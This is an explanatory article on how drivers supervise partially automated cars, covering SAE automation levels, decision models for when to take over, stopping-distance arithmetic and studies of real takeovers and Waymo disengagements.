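# How drivers supervise partially automated cars: when they intervene and why they become complacent

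## What a supervising driver has to do

A partially automated car steers and controls its own speed while a supervising driver watches the road and steps in when the automation errs. On most trips the driver has little to do physically, because the car holds its lane and keeps its distance from the traffic ahead. Supervising is difficult because the automation makes rare mistakes, often without warning, and the driver has a few seconds to notice and correct them. Boring tasks make it hard even for trained operators to stay attentive, a problem that researchers recognised around 1950, as the vehicle-safety engineer Koopman notes in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*. Partial automation has brought such a task into ordinary cars, and most of the people who now perform it never trained as operators.

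### Level 2 and Level 3

The usual terms come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that sorts driving automation into six levels, from none (Level 0) to full (Level 5). At Level 1, the car controls either steering or speed. A familiar example is adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead. At Level 2, or partial driving automation, the car controls both steering and speed. Automatic emergency braking does not count towards any level because it acts only momentarily and does not change the driver's role. The level describes the feature in use, not the car, so a driver who switches on cruise control and lane centring on the motorway goes from Level 0 to Level 2, and returns to Level 0 when they switch both off at the exit.

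The definition of Level 2 allows silent failures, which are automation errors that come with no warning to the driver. The driver is supposed to notice the problem and prevent a crash. Koopman writes that, in practice, people often presume the human is responsible for any crash, even if the automation was doing the steering and braking.

At Level 3 the system also takes over the watching, so the driver may attend to something else but has to take the wheel when the system requests it. According to *Level of Driving Automation*, a summary of the standard's role table, the Level 2 driver performs the whole driving task immediately whenever that is "required or desired", while the Level 3 user has to be receptive to a request to intervene and respond to it in a timely manner. Inagaki (2018) describes a weakness of Level 3 in *レベル 3 の自動運転* ("Level 3 automated driving"). The system relies on the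 driver to perceive the request promptly, understand the situation and take control, and it stops operating after a fixed time. If the driver misses the request or hesitates too long over what to do, neither the driver nor the system is then controlling the car. Even so, the Level 3 driver's time to respond starts with a signal, whereas at Level 2 it starts when the problem arises, whether or not the driver has seen it.

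In guidance cited in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026), the US road-safety regulator acknowledges that an average driver may see no difference between a very good Level 2 system and a Level 3 one. Some Level 2 cars now turn at junctions and stop for red lights, and are informally called "Level 2+". They stay at Level 2 because the manufacturer says that a human supervisor is responsible for safety. A driver therefore cannot tell from how well the car drives whether they have to supervise it.

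The standard assigns roles according to how the system is designed, so a driver who stops watching is still the driver. It does not establish whether a person can supervise the system effectively. Koopman argues that some errors, such as a sudden swerve or burst of acceleration, develop faster than an ordinary driver can correct them, and that these are design defects for which the supervisor should not be blamed. Mukherjee and colleagues similarly object that owners carry legal and moral responsibility without the training or information the role requires.

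### Who supervises

Owners are by far the largest group. The best-known system they supervise is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. The driver chooses a destination, and the car steers, brakes, picks lanes and crosses junctions along the route. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) call the driver's role "active supervision" in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*. A footnote in Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reads "Active driver supervision required; does not make the vehicle autonomous."

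In October 2026 Tesla reported 1.74 million active FSD subscriptions (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla FSD ‘subscriptions’ hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk’s pay package wants*), up from 1.04 million a year earlier. The count includes people who bought the software outright as well as monthly subscribers, but excludes free trials. It doesn't measure how many hours these customers spend supervising the system. In North America, 75% of Tesla's deliveries included FSD in the third quarter, up from 55% in the second (Stumpf, *Tesla Says 75% Of New Car Buyers Subscribe To FSD*). More people have some Level 2 system, because lane centring combined with adaptive cruise control is common in high-end newer cars of other makes. Rivals are also extending their systems to city streets. Mercedes-Benz planned to open early access to MB.Drive Assist Pro, which assists from starting point to destination, in selected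 Californian cities in December 2026 (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*).

An owner's preparation can consist of just an email. Before drivers first used the beta version of FSD, Tesla told them to keep their hands on the wheel, pay extra attention to the road and avoid complacency, according to *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (Nordhoff, 2024), an interview study of 103 users of Tesla's systems. Nobody checks afterwards whether owners have understood, and they decide for themselves when to step in. Owners use the system because they want an easier trip, though some interviewees also switched it on to try out a new software release and find its limits.

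Test drivers, also known as safety drivers or safety operators, are paid to supervise a prototype. Their employer trains them, chooses the route and shift length, and can order them to take over at the first doubt or to let the prototype continue a little longer so that engineers can see what it does. Braking early makes the ride a little less smooth for an owner, but when a test driver does it, the company may also lose an observation it wanted. Formal training does not cover everything, and in a 2023 study by Chu and colleagues, summarised by Mukherjee and colleagues, 26 test drivers relied heavily on what they had learned informally from one another. The task is nearly the same as an owner's. Koopman finds it hard in practice to distinguish a Level 4 prototype with a safety driver from a Level 2 car with its owner at the wheel, since in each a person watches the automation and is supposed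 to intervene when it goes wrong.

Safety monitors in robotaxis, which are meant to eventually run without a driver, supervise with paying passengers aboard. They do not always sit behind the wheel. When Tesla opened its robotaxi pilot in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, the monitor rode in the passenger seat, out of reach of the pedals, which limited how the monitor could intervene. Tesla's update for the second quarter of 2026 lists a safety driver for its service in the San Francisco Bay Area and unsupervised operation, still expanding, in several cities in Texas and Florida. A supervisor may also work from a remote office, and Koopman raises the possibility of one remote person watching ten vehicles at once.

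### The task in five steps

An ordinary situation shows what a supervising driver has to do. A car with its automation on is travelling along a motorway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), 45 metres behind another car at the same speed. The car ahead begins to brake, slowing by 3 metres per second every second. The automation does not react or give a warning.

The driver's first task is to watch, and this must already be under way before anything happens. The driver keeps track of the car ahead and the adjacent lanes, and must also know whether the automation is on and what it normally does in similar traffic. Supervising drivers spend nearly all their time on this step, with no visible result.

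Next, the driver has to notice the problem. The brake lights ahead are easy to see, but the driver must also notice that their own car should be slowing down by now and isn't. Someone driving by hand doesn't have to detect this, because they do the braking themselves.

Then the driver has to judge whether the automation is just responding late or has failed. Many systems brake later than their owners would, so a second of inaction is weak evidence of failure. Besides predicting the traffic, as in an ordinary car, the driver has to predict what the automation will do. The amount of doubt that justifies stepping in depends on how bad a needless intervention would be compared with a late one.

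The driver has little time to do this, although it does not seem that way at first. A common measure of urgency is time-to-collision, the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In this scene, it falls as follows.

| Seconds since the car ahead braked | Gap (metres) | Closing speed (metres per second) | Time-to-collision (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.5 | 3 | 14.5 |
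| 2 | 39 | 6 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 31.5 | 9 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 21 | 12 | 1.8 |

After one second the driver seems to have plenty of time, but three seconds later almost none is left, because the gap shrinks while the closing speed rises.

Acting means braking, steering or both. The time budget is the span between the first sign of a problem and the last moment at which an intervention can prevent harm. Suppose the driver can brake at 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. After *t* seconds the gap is 45 − 1.5*t*² metres and the closing speed is 3*t* metres per second. Once the driver brakes, the closing speed falls by 5 metres per second every second (8 minus the 3 of the car ahead), and the gap shrinks by another (3*t*)² / (2 × 5) = 0.9*t*² metres before the two speeds match. The cars stay apart only if 45 − 1.5*t*² is larger than 0.9*t*², so the time budget is about 4.3 seconds.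 In that time the driver has to notice the problem, judge it and move a foot to the brake.

Whether a driver can respond in time depends on the driver's state. Koopman defines perception-response time as the interval between when a person could perceive a situation and when they start to respond. It is a fraction of a second at best, but can reach tens of seconds in complex situations that require thought. Drivers who have mentally tuned out can take just as long to understand what is happening around them. In the motorway scene, an alert driver can watch the gap for two seconds and still brake in time, but a driver whose mind has wandered cannot, even while looking at the road.

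The last step is to confirm that the danger has passed. The driver checks that the gap has stopped shrinking and that the car behind has slowed too, then checks the state of the automation. A Level 2 system must disengage immediately when the driver requests it, and in many cars pressing the brake pedal is such a request. A driver who has braked may therefore now have to steer as well. If the automation is off but the driver relaxes, thinking it has resumed, that creates a new hazard.

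### Interventions, disengagements and takeover requests

An intervention is any action by the supervising driver that overrides or ends the automation's control. A disengagement is the switch from automated to manual control, whether the driver or the system causes it. Nordhoff uses the word the same way. Either can happen without the other. In many cars, a driver can intervene without disengaging the automation by pressing the accelerator when the system is slow to move through a gap. The system can also disengage without an intervention, by switching itself off because the driver has stopped paying attention. Some disengagements are unrelated to danger. Nordhoff's interviewees also turned the automation off because they enjoyed driving, or because they had reached the end of the trip and the car could not park itself.

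A takeover request, which does not occur in the motorway scene, is a signal from the system for the driver to resume control. SAE's standard used the term "take-over request" in 2014 and changed it to "request to intervene" in 2016. Level 3 depends on this signal, but Standardland's *Level 3 ADS* notes that the user may also step in unasked, for instance after a failure in the vehicle. Some Level 2 cars issue such requests too, but the driver's job is to step in when needed without waiting for one.

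An intervention is unneeded if the automation would have handled the situation safely, and missed if the automation needed help and the driver intervened too late or not at all. A crash or near miss may reveal a missed intervention, but an unneeded one is much harder to identify. If the driver in the scene brakes after two seconds, nobody in the car can tell whether the automation would have braked half a second later.

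Trust is the driver's expectation that the automation will handle a situation without help. It usually grows as the automation performs well, and it can differ between situations. For example, a driver whose car handles traffic lights well but stop signs poorly may relax at lights and stay ready to intervene at stop signs.

Automation complacency means watching the automation less closely than its real failure rate and the stakes call for. A driver can trust the car to brake and still watch the gap to the car ahead, so driver monitoring systems use sensors and software to assess attention from behavior such as gaze direction and phone use.

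## Whether to intervene at any doubt or wait for clear danger

A driver who suspects that the automation has missed something can take over at once or wait until its behaviour is clearly unsafe. Taking over at any doubt leads to more unneeded interventions, but waiting makes it more likely that the driver will miss a necessary one. No driver can avoid both mistakes completely, so the choice depends on how much harm each could do and how much the driver can find out in the time left.

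### The intervention threshold

A first approach is to compare the expected losses from intervening and from waiting. Let *p* be the probability that the automation will fail here and cause an accident unless the driver prevents it. Let *E* be the loss from an unneeded intervention, *M* the loss from the accident, and *s* the probability that intervening prevents the accident.

A driver who does nothing faces an expected cost of *pM*. A driver who intervenes can lose in two ways. With probability 1 − *p* the automation would have coped, and the intervention costs *E* for nothing. With probability *p* the car did need help, but in a fraction 1 − *s* of those cases the intervention fails and the accident happens anyway. Intervening is therefore cheaper when

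(1 − *p*)*E* + *p*(1 − *s*)*M* < *pM*.

Subtracting *p*(1 − *s*)*M* from both sides leaves (1 − *p*)*E* < *psM*, and solving for *p* gives the intervention threshold:

*p* > *E* / (*E* + *sM*).

Suppose needless braking does 1 unit of harm in discomfort and lost time, the accident does 10,000 units, and intervening always works (*s* = 1). The threshold for intervening is then a 1/10,001 chance of an accident, or about 1 in 10,000. A driver who is 99.9% sure that the car will avoid the accident should still take over, because the remaining 1 in 1,000 chance is about ten times the threshold.

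The figure of 10,000 is illustrative. If the worst likely outcome is a scraped bumper in a car park, the accident may be only 100 times as bad as a needless intervention, and the threshold rises to about 1%. If a pedestrian could die, the threshold falls far below 1 in 10,000. It also depends on whose losses are counted. An employer who penalises interventions raises *E* for the test driver, but not for other road users.

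Intervening does not always work. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes a simulator experiment in which 32 drivers met a Level 2 system that reached its limit in a bend, and none stayed in their lane. A lower *s*, the chance that intervening works, raises the threshold to about 1 in 5,000 at *s* = 0.5 and 1 in 1,000 at *s* = 0.1, because an intervention that seldom helps is worth making only when danger is more likely. But if *s* is low because drivers start too late, they should start sooner rather than tolerate more doubt. *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Osyk, 2019) makes supervisors' effectiveness in practice part of the safety case for any road-test programme, alongside the failures that the developer expects.

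### Telling danger from safety

The driver does not know *p* and has only an impression, such as a feeling that the car is approaching a junction too fast. The driver must decide whether that impression is strong enough to act on. Signal detection theory describes such decisions using two separate measures. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell danger from safety, and the criterion is how strong an impression must be before the person acts.

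Each scene can be scored by how dangerous it looks to the driver. Scenes in which the automation is about to fail score higher on average than scenes it will handle, but the scores overlap because some safe scenes look alarming and some failures look harmless at first. Sensitivity, written *d′* ("d prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. At *d′* = 0 the driver is guessing. The criterion is the score at which the driver acts. It is usually expressed as β, the likelihood of that score among failures divided by its likelihood among safe scenes.

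The table shows one driver, with a *d′* of 2, under three criteria, assuming that both sets of scores are normally distributed with the same spread.

| Criterion | β | Unneeded interventions (share of safe scenes) | Missed interventions (share of failures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.14 | 50% | 2% |
| Neutral | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| Strict | 7.4 | 2% | 50% |

A stricter criterion leads to fewer unneeded interventions but more missed ones, and doesn't make the driver any better at spotting failures. Higher sensitivity (*d′*) can reduce both errors. At a *d′* of 3, a driver who intervenes needlessly in 2% of safe scenes misses 16% of the failures, compared with 50% at a *d′* of 2. Closer attention or better knowledge of what the car can't handle may raise sensitivity, while telling drivers to "be careful" probably just shifts their criterion.

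The best criterion depends on how rare failures are as well as on the costs. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) derives it from the probability of a signal and the ratio of costs and benefits. If *P* is the share of scenes in which the automation fails, then in the symbols above the best value of β is

((1 − *P*) / *P*) × *E* / (*sM*).

*P* varies enormously between cars. *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, an essay written after early crashes of automated cars, cites reports that Uber's prototypes needed real help from the safety driver about once every 13 miles, and Google's once every 80,000. If a car meets ten scenes per mile in which something could go wrong, and the costs are the same as before, the best β is about 0.013 for the car that needs help every 13 miles. Its driver should take over unless the scene looks so safe that the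 driver's impression of it is nearly 80 times as likely in a safe scene as in a failure. For the car that needs help every 80,000 miles, the best β is about 80, so its driver should leave the automation alone unless the evidence of danger is strong. The threshold of 1 in 10,000 is the same for both drivers, but the second driver needs much stronger evidence of danger to reach it.

Tang, Lu and You (2026), in *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust*, used a driving simulator to measure sensitivity and criterion in 30 men aged 18 to 26 who had never driven with automation. Each man completed 20 trials with a Level 2 system and 20 with a Level 4 system. In five trials in each set, a real hazard appeared and the automation failed. The other fifteen were safe, although some contained a false sign of system failure. With the Level 2 system, participants kept their hands on the wheel and watched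 a tablet display, and the scoring penalised them for braking when nothing was wrong. With the Level 4 system, they could rest their hands and had a display on the windscreen.

Sensitivity (*d′*) was 0.81 at Level 2 and 0.28 at Level 4, with no reliable difference in the overall tendency to brake. Participants who had to supervise were therefore better at telling hazards from false alarms. But a *d′* of 0.81 is still low. With no bias toward or against braking, a driver with that sensitivity would catch about two-thirds of the hazards and brake needlessly in about a third of the safe trials.

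Participants with a stricter criterion at Level 2 showed a smaller gain in sensitivity over Level 4. Tang and colleagues suggest that reluctance to intervene can cancel the benefit of watching. The evidence for this is thin. Five hazards per condition give only a rough estimate of how many a person would catch, and *d′* and β come from the same few braking decisions, so a chance error in one carries over to the other. Participants also used the two systems in a fixed order and with different displays. An accident in a simulator injures no one, so their criterion may mostly reflect the scoring.

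### What a second of waiting buys

The longer drivers watch, the more they see of what the automation is doing. *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* (2024) models this as evidence that builds up until the total reaches a threshold and the driver takes over. The evidence is the difference between how the automation follows the car ahead and how the driver would. That difference can come from a fault or from an unfamiliar driving style, so waiting helps only if the driver can learn to tell the two apart.

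Waiting also leaves the driver less time to stop. If a driver approaching a stopped car at 100 km/h (27.8 metres per second) takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car travels about 42 metres (27.8 × 1.5) before braking begins. That reaction time is within the range of 1.18 to 1.74 seconds that *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* reports for steering reactions under partial automation. Braking at 6 metres per second squared then takes about another 64 metres (27.8² / (2 × 6)), so the driver must start to respond at least about 106 metres from the stopped car to avoid hitting it.

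If the driver waits one second longer, the car has 36.5 metres left for braking and hits the stopped car at about 66 km/h. For a delay of *t* seconds, the impact speed in metres per second is the square root of 2 × 6 × 27.8 × *t*, as long as the driver brakes before the collision.

| Delay after the last safe moment (seconds) | Impact speed (km/h) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21 |
| 0.25 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 46 |
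| 1 | 66 |
| 2 | 93 |

The first fractions of a second of delay past the last safe moment add the most to the impact speed. A driver who aims for that moment but underestimates the 106 metres by a tenth hits the stopped car at about 41 km/h. Late braking still helps, since an impact at 66 km/h has 43% of the energy of one at 100 km/h. For late interventions, it makes sense to read *s* as the share of the harm that the driver prevents.

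The same costs show how long waiting pays. Suppose that by waiting the driver would learn for certain whether the automation will brake. On average this saves (1 − *p*)*E*, the cost of intervening needlessly. If waiting also lowers the chance of a successful rescue by Δ*s*, it costs *p* × Δ*s* × *M*. Waiting is worthwhile only while

Δ*s* < (1 − *p*)*E* / (*pM*).

With *E* = 1 and *M* = 10,000, a driver who puts the risk at 1 in 1,000 should wait only if waiting lowers the chance of intervening successfully by no more than ten percentage points. That limit falls to one point at a risk of 1 in 100, and to less than a tenth of a point at 1 in 10. Well before the last safe moment, waiting barely lowers the chance of success, so even a worried driver can wait. Close to that moment, only a driver with very little doubt should keep waiting.

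A driver who waits to see whether the system will brake often finds out too late. An automated system that brakes for the stopped car at a gentle 3 metres per second squared has to start 129 metres away. The driver has to start braking by 106 metres, which leaves about 0.8 seconds to notice that the system has not. A system that normally brakes at 4 metres per second squared can start at 96 metres, when the driver can no longer stop in time. The driver then has to take over before the system would have acted, or rely on it without being able to check.

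Drivers can recover some of this time by preparing to brake. If resting a foot over the brake pedal shortens the reaction from 1.5 seconds to 1 second, the driver can safely wait until 92 metres away instead of 106. The automation stays on for another half second, and the driver sees more of what it does.

Research on crashes also suggests that drivers should watch how much margin remains. Louw et al. (2017) found that drivers were more likely to collide if they started avoiding the obstacle late relative to how fast it was approaching, but a long take-over time did not predict collisions. Drivers who collided began to act only when the time-to-collision had dropped below about 3.3 seconds. A slow response can therefore be safer than a quick one if the problem is further away. Inagaki and Itoh (2013) include the time left for a human to intervene in their framework for judging over-reliance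 on driver assistance. Letting the car brake by itself may be reasonable 200 metres from an obstacle but reckless at 110 metres.

### The case for intervening early

The main argument for taking over at any doubt is that a crash is far worse than an unnecessary takeover. Drivers cannot judge risk precisely enough to apply a threshold of 1 in 10,000. Risks of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 both feel like near certainty that nothing will happen, though only the first exceeds the threshold. By the time a driver feels any doubt, the risk may already be high enough to justify taking over.

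Judgement is also slow. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, participants took about a second longer to brake at Level 2 than when driving by hand, after adjustment for trial order. They had little to decide in the manual condition because they braked in every trial. Some of the extra second at Level 2 may be spent working out whether the automation needs help. A driver who takes over at any doubt can skip much of that deliberation. In the stopped-car example, a driver who brakes a second later hits the car at 66 km/h instead of stopping in time.

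An early intervention can be gentler too. A driver who responds 170 metres from the stopped car, 2.3 seconds before the last safe moment, needs to brake at only 3 metres per second squared. If the automation would have coped, the passengers feel only an ordinary slowdown. A driver who waits and then takes over needlessly at 106 metres brakes twice as hard and gives the traffic behind less warning. *E* therefore rises during the wait, and the simple threshold formula does not include this rise.

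The robotaxi company Waymo has estimated what its test drivers prevented. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that the company's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators at the wheel, plus 65,000 miles with no one at the wheel. For each disengagement, the researchers simulated what the car would have done if the operator had left the automation on. In 27 cases, the simulation ended in contact with another road user. The cars had 20 actual contacts over the same miles, and in two of these the operator's intervention made the outcome milder.

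One of the 27 involved a car driving the wrong way in the Waymo car's lane late at night. In the simulation, the Waymo car detected it and braked to a stop in its lane, and the other car hit it at 29 mph (47 km/h). The automation had broken no traffic rule, but there would probably have been a crash without the operator. A supervising driver's *p* should therefore include accidents that other people cause, as well as the automation's own errors.

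The case for early intervention is strongest when failures are fairly common and the driver can respond gently. *Safety Drivers for Robocars* compares the safety driver to a driving instructor, who often has a second brake pedal and uses it when the pupil does something alarming. An instructor expects a pupil to make mistakes, so a doubt about the pupil is usually good evidence of a real problem. The comparison fits a prototype that needs help every few miles, but it fits much less well when the automation goes months without a serious error, because nearly all of the driver's doubts will be false alarms.

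Waymo's data do not show how common such false alarms are. In more than 99.9% of the disengagements, there would have been no contact even without the disengagement, but that figure covers disengagements for every reason, and only a tiny fraction were related to safety. An intervention that was not needed to avoid contact may still have prevented a near miss.

### The case for waiting

A needless intervention can cause a crash. In October 2018 a Waymo car was driving itself along El Camino Real in Mountain View, California, at about 21 mph, in the middle of three lanes. A car on its left began to move into the middle lane to get around a lorry. According to Waymo's collision report (2018), the test driver took manual control "out of an abundance of caution" and began changing lanes to the right. A motorcyclist travelling at about 28 mph had just entered the right lane to overtake. The car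 and the motorcycle collided, and the rider reported injuries.

Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) reports that the automation had been tracking both the merging car and the motorcycle. In Waymo's simulation, the car slowed down and shifted slightly within its own lane, without a collision. This is Waymo's account of its own product, and no one can rerun the event on the road. Still, a system that sees in all directions would plausibly have done better than a driver watching the car ahead. The test driver's mistake was swerving into a lane without seeing who was in it. Taking over and braking in lane would have been close to what the simulated car did, so the crash is better evidence against sudden steering than against early intervention in general.

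The threshold formula can include this danger. If an unneeded intervention has a probability *h* of causing an accident, its expected cost rises from *E* to *E* + *hM*. With the earlier costs and *h* at 1 in 1,000, the expected cost is 11 units instead of 1, and the threshold rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900. At *h* = 1 in 100, the threshold is about 1%. Waiting can therefore be right when a driver would have to swerve blindly, even with a real doubt about the automation. With light braking on an empty road, *h* is close to zero, so this danger gives the driver little reason to wait.

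Braking in traffic carries some risk. *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* uses simulations to follow the disturbance from a driver's takeover as it passes back through a line of human-driven cars. A driver following too closely may hit the car that brakes. Such rear-end crashes are common but usually mild. In the US figures that Schwall and colleagues cite for urban roads with limits up to 45 mph, they make up 34% of collisions and 5% of fatal ones. Crashes in which a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist make up only 2% of collisions but 33% of fatal ones. On a city street, braking for a pedestrian whom the automation may have missed is therefore usually worth the risk. Braking may not be worth it on a motorway, when a heavy lorry is close behind and the driver has only a vague unease about the car's behaviour.

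The driver may also be a worse judge than the automation. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that companies install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. The operator cannot follow the computer's decisions in real time and can judge only whether they seem acceptable. An operator who has to act quickly after a period of monitoring also has minimal information to act on. Bainbridge was writing mainly about industrial plants, but the test driver in Mountain View was in much the same position.

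Drivers do not immediately regain good judgement when they take control. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models the first seconds after a takeover with three human limits: noisy estimates of distance, an exaggerated response to objects that rapidly grow larger in view, and a delay between deciding and acting. A driver with these limits might brake or steer too hard to avoid a car that the automation had already accounted for.

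Whether this is a reason to wait depends on how often the automation fails. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, propose choosing between a human and a machine by their rates of misses and false alarms, weighted by the loss from each outcome and the prior probability of a failure. Suppose a driver misses 10% of failures and intervenes needlessly in 1% of safe scenes, with *E* and *M* as before. If the automation fails in 1 scene in 100,000, the average loss per scene is 0.1 units without supervision and about 0.02 with it. At 1 failure in a million scenes, the average loss is 0.01 units without supervision and slightly more, 0.011, with it. Supervision by this driver reduces the average loss only if the automation fails more often than about once in 900,000 scenes.

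For an intervention to be sensible, a driver only has to be better than the automation in the situations where they intervene, not overall. Anyone can see that the car is not slowing for a red light, but few drivers can tell whether the lane beside them is free while they are looking ahead. Drivers therefore have more reason to trust their own judgement about visible danger in front than about a manoeuvre that depends on traffic they have not checked.

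The remaining argument for waiting is that it helps developers learn what their system can do. When a test driver takes over, the company can't see what the automation would have done next. *Safety Drivers for Robocars* makes this point about software that runs silently while a person drives. Once the software would steer or accelerate differently from the person, nobody can observe how it would have fared. Similarly, if test drivers always take over before a difficult merge, the company may never learn whether its car can handle one.

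Simulation can help estimate what would have happened if the driver had not intervened. Schwall and colleagues took the software version the car had been using and ran it on the recorded sensor data, starting from the car's position and speed at the disengagement. If the simulated car's path overlapped with another road user's recorded path, they also modelled how that person would have responded. A driver behind, for example, would probably have slowed for a car that was slowing. The method works best over the few seconds after a disengagement, because the scene up to that point is real. They call the results "informative, but not definitive", since different assumptions about human reactions can change whether the simulation ends in a crash. For a developer deciding how much risk to accept on public roads, an imperfect answer from a simulator is usually preferable to a better one that requires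 a driver to delay intervening near a pedestrian.

Developers also use takeovers to train the automation, and waiting to intervene can make this data worse. A log records when control passed to the driver, but not when a correction should have begun. In most takeovers with braking or steering, the driver had already begun to act while the system was still on, according to *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026). *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) studies learning systems in general and finds that late corrections can significantly degrade what a system learns. They show it how to recover from a large error but may not teach it to correct a small one. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) tries to repair takeover data from real driving by shifting the human corrections earlier in half-second steps. It also keeps alternatives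 based on the automation's own plans, for cases in which the driver did not need to take over.

Taking over too early can also make training less effective. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) trained a driving model in simulation, with a stronger AI driver taking over instead of a person. They note that premature takeovers keep the model from experiencing critical situations, while late ones may leave too little room for a correction. Their method looks for a point when ordinary braking is no longer enough but a safe correction is still possible. A computer can search for that point by simulating several manoeuvres at each step, but a test driver has to guess, and on a public road guessing a few tenths of a second too late can injure someone.

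## When ordinary drivers intervene

Few owners follow a stated rule for when to take over. Researchers use recordings of disengagements to infer what drivers do, and interviews and comments recorded at the wheel to infer why. This evidence suggests that drivers usually intervene well before a crash is imminent, and that many interventions have nothing to do with danger.

### Before and after a takeover

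In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou analysed recordings from 364 drivers. Their dataset, ADAS-TO, has 16,446 clips from 99 car models. Each clip holds 20 seconds of road video and vehicle signals, centred on the moment the driver-assistance system switched off.

In about 60% of the clips, the disengagement was routine because the driver was turning, changing lanes, or stopping for a traffic light or sign. Wang and Zhou excluded those clips and analysed 6,206 in which the driver was staying in lane or following another car. With no turn or stop to make, a driver who takes over is more likely to be responding to traffic or to the automation.

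In 65.6% of cases where drivers braked or steered, they began before the system disengaged. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, and in many cars pressing the brake switches the system off. This timing therefore depends partly on how each system switches off, and it doesn't measure how long drivers hesitated before acting.

The danger often continued after drivers took over. In 2,031 of the clips, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead at disengagement. In 78.5% of these, time-to-collision fell lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time-to-collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. Wang and Zhou count a closing situation as resolved once the gap stops shrinking or time-to-collision recovers to its earlier level. They estimate that half had resolved 2.1 seconds after disengagement, and about three-quarters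 after five seconds.

Time-to-collision can fall even when the driver is braking hard enough to avoid a collision. Let *s* be the gap, *c* the closing speed and *b* the rate at which braking reduces the closing speed. Time-to-collision is *s*/*c*, and it changes at a rate of −1 + *sb*/*c*², so it rises only when *b* is greater than *c*²/*s*. With a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of 6 metres per second, *b* must exceed 1.2 metres per second squared. At a steady 0.8, time-to-collision falls at first, but the cars don't collide, because the gap shrinks by 6² / (2 × 0.8) = 22.5 metres before their speeds match, leaving 7.5 metres.

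The recordings also can't show that taking over made matters worse. Drivers tend to take over when a gap is already closing, and nobody knows how the automation would have handled the next five seconds.

### Looming

Wang and Zhou looked at looming to find out what prompts drivers to take over. They define looming as the closing speed divided by the distance to the vehicle ahead, which is the inverse of time-to-collision. If a car is 40 metres ahead and the gap is closing at 4 metres per second, looming is 0.1 per second and time-to-collision is 10 seconds.

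Drivers can see looming without knowing the distance to the car ahead or the closing speed, *c*. A car of width *W* at distance *s* fills an angle of about *W*/*s* in the driver's view, and that angle grows at a rate of about *Wc*/*s*². Dividing the growth rate by the angle gives the looming, *c*/*s*. When looming is 0.1 per second, the image of the car ahead grows by 10% a second.

At high speed, drivers detect looming late. *Modeling Drivers' Takeover from Conditional Automation* (Dinparastdjadid, 2020) cites 0.0036 radians per second as the slowest growth in a car's visual angle that people can detect. At 100 km/h, a driver approaching a stopped car 1.8 metres wide reaches that threshold about 118 metres away. In the earlier stopped-car example, the driver had to start responding by 106 metres. Looming alone would leave less than half a second to spare, so the driver also needs other cues,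 such as brake lights or a queue further ahead.

Wang and Zhou wanted to know whether drivers take over when the automation lets looming grow more than a person would. They first fitted a standard car-following formula to 822 clips in which the driver kept following the same vehicle for at least five seconds after taking over. In this formula, braking is proportional to looming and stronger at higher speeds. For periods when the automation was still driving, they then simulated what a person who brakes this way would have done over the previous second. Excess looming is the actual looming minus the simulated looming.

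Suppose the car ahead is 40 metres away and the gap is closing at 4 metres per second. If the automation does nothing for a second, the gap shrinks to 36 metres and looming, the closing speed divided by the gap, rises to 0.11 per second. A human driver might by then have cut the closing speed to 3.3 metres per second, which would bring looming down to 0.09 per second, so the excess under automation is 0.02 per second.

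Each 0.01 per second of excess looming was associated with about 20% higher odds of disengagement in the next quarter-second, after adjustment for speed, closing speed and looming itself. In the example, the odds would be about 45% higher. Drivers therefore seem to respond both to the closing gap and to braking that comes later than a person's would. The effect over any single quarter-second is small. Disengagement followed 1.8% of the intervals Wang and Zhou sampled, and 20% higher odds would raise that to about 2.2%.

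Excess looming also adds little to prediction. Given one interval that ended in disengagement and one that did not, a model without excess looming assigns the higher risk to the right interval 75.6% of the time. Adding it raises this to 76.5%. Most of the model's predictive power comes from simpler measures, such as how fast the gap is closing.

All the recordings come from people who use openpilot, driver-assistance software that can either control a car or only log what the factory system does. The factory system was driving in about two-thirds of the clips. People who install such software and share their logs are probably more interested in automation than most owners and more practised at supervising it. The simulated human may also be unrepresentative, because it copies drivers who had just taken over. If those drivers were alarmed, they may have braked harder than people normally do,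 which would make the automation look slow by comparison.

### How doubt builds up

Evidence-accumulation models describe how a driver goes from noticing something odd to acting on it. In these models, the driver keeps adding new impressions to a running total of doubt, rather than comparing a single impression with a criterion as in signal detection theory.

The driver starts with some doubt about the car, which may be higher in people who distrust automation. The driver continually compares what the car is doing with what they would do themselves. Any difference adds to their doubt, faster in some people than in others, and random variation in what they perceive raises or lowers it. The driver takes over when their doubt reaches a threshold, which happens sooner when the difference is larger.

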